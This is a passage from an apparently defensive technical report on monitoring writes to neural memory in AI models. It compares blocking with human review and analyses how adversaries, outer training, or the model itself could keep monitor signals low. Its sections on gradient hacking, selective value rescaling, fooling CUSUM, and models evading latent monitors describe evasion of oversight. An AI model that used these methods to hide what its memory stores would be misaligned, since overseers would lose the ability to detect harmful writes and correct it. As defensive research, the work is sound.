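A lasting write can leave earlier safety tests out of date, so an operator needs a way to renew the claims based on them. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) discuss this for systems that predict the consequences of actions such as a robot's movements. They use "assurance renewal" to mean deciding whether an updated system can keep an earlier safety claim. They recommend isolating candidate data, testing each update on a fixed set of scenarios, releasing it gradually and keeping a saved state to return to. But they found little direct evidence on how to recertify continuously updated systems automatically.

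A replayed neural memory combines old and new content in a state that nobody has tested, unlike a restored state that has already passed its tests. The replayed memory should go through the same tests as any other update before the operator relies on it.

Testing after every write would be impractical at 10 million writes a day. An operator could instead make a narrower claim, for example that the memory is safe in its tested state and for up to 1,000 further writes from approved senders. To support that claim, the operator would have to test how much damage 1,000 such writes could do.

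### Choosing a response

Automatic blocking is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes by discarding useful writes. In the opening example, the hook alone would block about 1,100 harmless writes for every harmful one, so a harmful write would have to do at least 1,100 times as much harm as the loss of a useful one. After the second check, both ratios fall to about 1.2.

Human review can recover the harmless writes, but it may stop fewer of the harmful ones than automatic blocking. If reviewers caught harmful writes at the same rate as the testers in Anthropic's study, they would stop 11 of the 81 that reached them, while automatic blocking would stop them all. Reviewers might do better with a short queue and a clear account of what changed. If the system rejects held writes unless someone approves them, an overloaded team delays learning instead of letting harmful writes through.

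For memories that last across sessions, the operator can reduce the number of decisions by keeping each session's writes in a temporary memory and testing them together before merging them into the permanent one. Suppose the 10 million writes come from 50,000 sessions, and the 100 harmful writes are all in different sessions. Without a second check, the same detection and false positive rates would produce 589 alarms with a precision of 15%. But a test of a whole session might have a higher false positive rate, and each review would take longer.

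People may also pay more attention to a whole change than to its parts. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but approve 97% of individual prompts. Plans may need correcting more often, so this only weakly supports reviewing whole sessions.

A reasonable policy would depend on how long the memory lasts and how serious the harm could be.

| How long the memory lasts | Minor or reversible harm | Serious or irreversible harm |
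|---|---|---|
| One request | Log at most | Require approval for the action, not the write |
| One session | Skip writes that fail two checks | Skip these writes and require approval for serious actions |
| Many sessions, one user | Test each session's writes before merging, and ask the user about doubtful ones | Hold the merge until it passes tests and a review |
| Shared by many users | Hold writes that fail two checks for review | Accept writes only from approved senders, and review them before merging |

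For a memory that lasts for one request, a reviewer would usually answer too late, and the text can still influence the model through attention. Checking what the model is about to do makes more sense. In *MemSecBench*, malicious content passed the final writing stage in 84.2% of cases but led to the intended harm in 50.3%, so there is still a chance to prevent harm after a bad write. An approval step before a payment or a deletion would also cover harmful writes that were never flagged.

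If the operator of a shared memory has too few reviewers to check the alarms and no second check with a low enough false positive rate, neither review nor blocking is workable. In that case, it would be safer to keep the shared memory fixed and let each user's session learn separately.

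## Could an adversary or the model itself keep the signal quiet?

The detection rates discussed so far mostly assume that nobody is trying to make harmful writes look ordinary. But an outsider could choose text that keeps the write signal low, outer training could unintentionally favour writes with low signals, or the model itself could use information about the monitor to influence what its memory stores. Researchers have tested attacks by outsiders on related detectors, but the concern about outer training rests mainly on the mathematics of the update rule, and the concern about the model itself is largely conceptual.

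### An outsider who chooses the text

Perplexity filters show how a detector of unusual text can become less useful. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) found that these filters stopped nearly all the machine-made attack strings of the time. Attackers who adapted to the filter almost always got past a version that averaged over the whole prompt. They got past a version that checked short stretches much less often, and their attacks became weaker. Jain and colleagues judged the defence a success against the methods then available, although it flagged about one harmless prompt in ten. Two years later, all the readable attacks in the Google DeepMind tests described earlier passed the filter.

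Lowering perplexity made the 2023 attacks less effective because they depended on strange strings of characters. A false statement about refunds doesn't need strange text, so an attacker may be able to make it look familiar without weakening the attack.

*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) identifies when evading a detector must also weaken the attack. It studies an agent that stores text entries and retrieves the ones most similar to a user's question. A planted entry works only if it closely resembles the questions it targets, so the detector flags new entries that are unusually similar to past questions. Any gradual change that lowers this similarity also makes the agent less likely to retrieve the entry. Gowda proves that this protection depends on the detector's score always rising with how well an entry serves the attacker's goal. Otherwise, some entries can serve that goal better while scoring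 lower on the detector.

Surprise does not meet this condition, because the false refund instruction produces a smaller reading when the memory already holds similar notes, even though it can do just as much harm. A surprise alarm may also check for the wrong feature, since it responds to unfamiliar entries and the planted entries in *MEMSAD* stand out by resembling earlier questions too closely.

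Even when a score meets the condition, the proof doesn't fully cover real text, because it applies to gradual changes in an entry's numerical representation, and text changes one word at a time. In Gowda's tests, combined defences caught every attack of the three main types without a false alarm, but replacing words with synonyms evaded detection and hardly reduced the attack's success. The paper is a single-author preprint, so these results need independent confirmation.

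### Small writes add up

A threshold on each write limits how far one write can move the memory, but not how far many writes can move it together. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* gives exact results for a simple detector that keeps a running average of the data it has accepted and rejects anything more than a fixed distance away. In the version that keeps adapting, the average changes the same way the delta rule changes a value stored under one key. The results therefore apply to a single item in a matrix memory that blocks surprising writes, if the memory uses no momentum or forgetting.

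The table shows roughly how many hostile items an attacker needs to shift an average that starts from 100 ordinary items, if no other data arrives. The shift is measured in multiples of the rejection distance.

| Shift | If all past items count equally | If each new item has a weight of 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 100 |
| 2 | 640 | 200 |
| 5 | 14,700 | 500 |

An average that weighs all its data equally becomes very hard to move, so it also stops adapting to legitimate changes. A neural memory with a steady step size behaves like the last column. In the paper's tests on real web traffic, attacks on a detector that kept adapting succeeded after replacing at most 35% of the initial data.

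Ordinary data pulls the average back towards its original position. If the attacker supplies a share *ν* of the data and the detector accepts all the ordinary data, the expected shift never exceeds

*ν* / (1 − *ν*)

times the rejection distance, however long the attack lasts. For an attacker who supplies 5% of the data, the limit is about 0.05. For one who supplies half, it is 1.

In a neural memory, the relevant share is probably how much of the text on one subject the attacker writes. Someone who writes 1% of a company's notes could still write half of the notes about refunds. The limit also holds only while the detector accepts ordinary data. Once the average has moved far enough, the detector starts to reject some of the data that would pull the average back, and the shift speeds up. The paper proposes restoring a safe state and pausing learning when the false alarm rate exceeds a set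 level. This works against a gradual shift, but anyone who can trigger false alarms on purpose could use it to stop the memory from learning.

### What an evader cannot avoid

Someone who wants to change what a matrix memory returns can keep every write small, but cannot keep the cumulative drift small. If *M*₀ is the saved state, *M* is the current memory and *q* is a query of length 1, the two memories' answers differ by (*M* − *M*₀)*q*, and

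‖(*M* − *M*₀)*q*‖ ≤ ‖*M* − *M*₀‖

The right-hand side is the cumulative drift. Shifting the retrieved value by a distance *δ* therefore requires a drift of at least *δ*, regardless of the number or wording of the attacker's writes. Changing a stored (3, 4) to (−3, −4) shifts it by 10, so the drift must be at least 10.

The same inequality means that a low drift reading limits how far the memory's outputs can have moved. If the drift is 0.3, the value returned for any query of length 1 has moved by at most 0.3 since the operator saved the reference state. Low surprise doesn't guarantee this, because the memory may already have absorbed the harmful content.

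The inequality doesn't hold for deep memories. The two-weight memory described earlier returns *a* × *b* × *k*. When *b* is 2 and *k* is 1, raising *a* from 2 to 3 is a drift of 1 but changes the answer from 4 to 6. The inequality also applies only when both memories receive the same query, and in a model with several memories, changes in an early one can alter the queries that reach later ones.

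Forgetting can set a second limit, on the total size of the memory. Suppose a Titans memory starts at zero, the momentum term *S* is never larger than *τ*, and the forgetting gate is never below *α*. The update rule then gives

‖*M*ₜ‖ ≤ (1 − *α*)‖*M*ₜ₋₁‖ + *τ*

Applying this repeatedly gives the sum *τ* + (1 − *α*)*τ* + (1 − *α*)²*τ* + …, which stays below *τ*/*α*. If *τ* is 0.1, the limit is 10 when *α* is 0.01 and 0.5 when *α* is 0.2. In the second case, no number of small writes can make a matrix memory return a value longer than 0.5 for a query of length 1.

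The cap has to apply to *S*, the amount added, not to write size, defined earlier as the net change after forgetting. Suppose the memory has size 10 and the forgetting gate is 0.01, so forgetting removes 0.1. If *S* adds 0.2 in the same direction as the existing content, the net change is 0.1. A cap of 0.1 on write size would allow this write and others like it, so the memory could grow without limit.

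*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) derives similar limits on the error an attacker can cause in an industrial control system by falsifying sensor readings without setting off an alarm. The error is bounded if the system naturally damps past disturbances, but may otherwise grow indefinitely.

In practice, the forgetting limit may not help much. The forgetting gate depends on the input, and outer training determines how it responds, so the design doesn't keep it above any minimum. An operator could impose a minimum, but this would weaken the memory. With a minimum of 0.2, at most 11% of the old content would remain after ten tokens, which defeats the purpose of a long-term memory. A minimum of 0.01 preserves more content, but the resulting limit of 10 still allows both (3, 4) and its opposite, each of which has length 5.

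Both limits have a more basic weakness because harmful shifts may be no larger than ordinary ones. Replacing a correct fact with a false one can require the same amount of drift as replacing an outdated fact with a correct one. A drift limit low enough to prevent the false update would then also prevent the correction.

### Outer training sets the scale of the signal

Two models can behave identically while one produces much larger write signals than the other. For example, *Federated Nested Learning* (2026) describes a Titans-based memory in which the same trained parameters produce the keys, the values and the step size, so outer training controls the scale of these signals.

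Suppose outer training shrinks every value to a tenth, and the layer that uses the memory's output multiplies it by ten. In a matrix memory that starts empty, the weights, gradients and momentum term all shrink to a tenth, but the model's final output is unchanged. The item (3, 4), which originally gave a gradient norm of 10, now gives 1 and falls below a threshold of 6. The gated gradient, write size and cumulative drift shrink by the same factor, so combining the five signals wouldn't help.

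An operator can correct for uniform shrinking by recalibrating the threshold on harmless text. Selective shrinking is harder to notice. Suppose the first number in each value carries general content and the second carries information about who may approve what. If outer training shrinks only the second number to a hundredth of its size and a later layer scales it back up, the model behaves the same. But what would have been an error of 8 in the second number now gives a gradient norm of 0.16 instead of 16. Most harmless text might still produce normal readings, because its errors are mainly in the first number, so recalibrating would barely change the threshold.

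The learned gates can also spread a write over more tokens. Without forgetting, one gradient contributes a total of its size times *θ*/(1 − *η*), where *θ* is the step size and *η* is the momentum gate. A step size of 0.125 with a momentum gate of 0.5 gives a factor of 0.25, and so does a step size of 0.025 with a momentum gate of 0.9, but the largest single addition in the second case is only a fifth as big. The model's behaviour would change somewhat, because the content takes longer to be written in full.

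These examples show only that outer training could make the signal quieter. *GradMem* (2026) describes a related design in which outer training runs through the memory-writing steps, so it can shape how the model writes to memory. We found no study of whether outer training makes writes quieter over time. The usual objective, predicting the next word, does not obviously reward quieter writes.

A penalty on writing could train a model to keep the signal quiet. Chen's robot memory learned to write less often under such a penalty, as Chen intended. A developer tired of false alarms might similarly penalise alarms during outer training to teach the model to avoid harmful writes. But the penalty would reward any change that kept the readings below the threshold. The model could learn to rescale the values, which wouldn't make its predictions worse and would be much easier than learning to recognise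 harmful content.

Evidence from a different kind of detector supports this concern. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) found that when detection rules are based on the size of a model's weights, an attacker can adjust the statistic being monitored. Penalising that statistic during training silenced the detector with no downside for the attacker, and the hidden behaviour remained. The experiments used small models and a synthetic task. The penalty was deliberate, but a well-meaning developer who penalised alarms would create the same incentive.

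### A model that knows about the monitor

Researchers use the term "gradient hacking" for a model deliberately influencing the updates to its own weights. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a conceptual study, gives the example of a model that performs well in training only if training leaves its goals unchanged. It lists as one barrier that a model may not have access to its own weights.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) calls the abilities required for gradient hacking "understudied", but considers gradient hacking highly unlikely until models can reason at length without producing intermediate text, evade probes that read their internal activations, and detect oversight. A developer could therefore argue that a model cannot gradient hack by showing that it lacks these abilities. The researchers knew of no evaluation that could rule out gradient hacking once models become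 very good at hidden reasoning and evading probes.

Both works discuss training in general, and a neural memory may remove one of the barriers. The inner update depends on keys and values the model computes from its own activations, so the model could influence a write without seeing or directly editing weights. A model that reads back its own notes and replies also chooses some of the text its memory stores. If it knew a monitor looked for surprise, it could phrase that text in familiar language, as an outsider could. But it would still have to predict how the wording affects the readings, which it normally cannot see.

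No published experiment appears to show a model influencing its own memory module to avoid a monitor. The nearest evidence comes from monitors that read activations. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) found that unmodified models did not evade such monitors when prompted to, but that a specially trained model did, using the monitor's earlier verdicts.

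This is a reason not to tell the model which of its writes raised an alarm. Hiding the verdicts may not be enough, because a model could notice that it fails to recall something it recently read. An operator could test whether a model is deliberately keeping the signal low by giving it the same material with and without a description of the monitor. If the description lowered the readings while the memory stored the same facts equally well, the model might be adapting to the monitor. A single difference could also arise because the description is extra text that the memory processes.

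### What the defences leave open

A monitor can catch small writes by adding up their readings. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a running total that adds each reading minus a fixed allowance and never falls below zero. If the allowance is 1 and each reading is 1.5, the total rises by 0.5 each time. An alarm set to go off when the total exceeds 5 would do so at the eleventh reading, while the same threshold applied to single readings would never trigger it. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) describes the method as more sensitive to small, persistent deviations than tests of one reading at a time.

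The improvement from using CUSUM can be modest. Murguia and Ruths compared it with a detector that checks each reading separately, assuming an attacker who never sets off either one. For a system with two measured outputs and false alarm rates between 1% and 10%, their formula implies that the maximum error the attacker can cause is about 1.5 to 2.1 times as large with the single-reading detector as with CUSUM. In their simulated chemical reactor, the ratio was 1.28.

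CUSUM also misses readings that never exceed the allowance, because they add nothing to its running total. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) shows that intermittent attacks can delay the alarm, since the total falls during the pauses. In a neural memory, a running total of surprise would also rise during a long, harmless document on a new subject. Cumulative drift doesn't fall just because an attacker pauses, but forgetting and legitimate learning also change it.

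A frozen reference offers no protection if outer training has made the values small, because the frozen copy of the memory receives the same small values as the live one. An operator could correct for uniform shrinking by dividing each recall error by the length of the value. If training had shrunk only part of the value, errors in that part would still be hidden.

If the developer keeps some checks out of training, the model isn't directly rewarded for passing them. These checks should measure what the model does, for example by asking it questions with known answers, because a penalty on one write signal can quieten the others too. The developer also must not use the results to choose which model to release. Training 20 versions and releasing the one that raises the fewest alarms favours quiet models, even though the alarms played no part in training. A check kept separate from both training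 and release decisions can still miss harm that its questions don't cover.

Using several signals makes evasion harder if the signals respond to different things. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) supplements an ordinary threshold detector with a test of whether the system's errors look random. An attacker avoiding both tests can't push the errors steadily in one direction. This reduces the possible damage but doesn't eliminate it, because the attacker can alternate the direction of the pushes. For a neural memory, a record of who sent the text or a test of the model's answers would add more than another number calculated from the same gradient.

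Extra signals also raise more false alarms. Suppose an operator sets an alarm on each of the 69 KDA layers in Kimi K3, with a false positive rate of 1% per layer. If the layers' errors were independent, about half of all harmless tokens would set off at least one alarm. The operator would have to raise the thresholds or require alarms from several layers at once, and either choice would make evasion easier.

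Keeping the thresholds private may slow an outsider down, but it is a weak defence on its own. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* follows Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should remain secure even if an attacker knows how it works. The paper also assumes that an attacker can estimate what the detector has learned by collecting similar data. An attacker could learn about a neural memory's threshold by checking whether the system later remembers what they wrote.

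CUSUM's current total is harder for an outsider to work out than a fixed threshold. Murguia and Ruths point out that an attacker who knows CUSUM's allowance and threshold still needs the complete history of readings to calculate the total. In a shared memory, that history would include text from other users, which an outsider usually cannot see. Secrecy does not protect against outer training, which can shrink the readings whether or not anyone knows the threshold.
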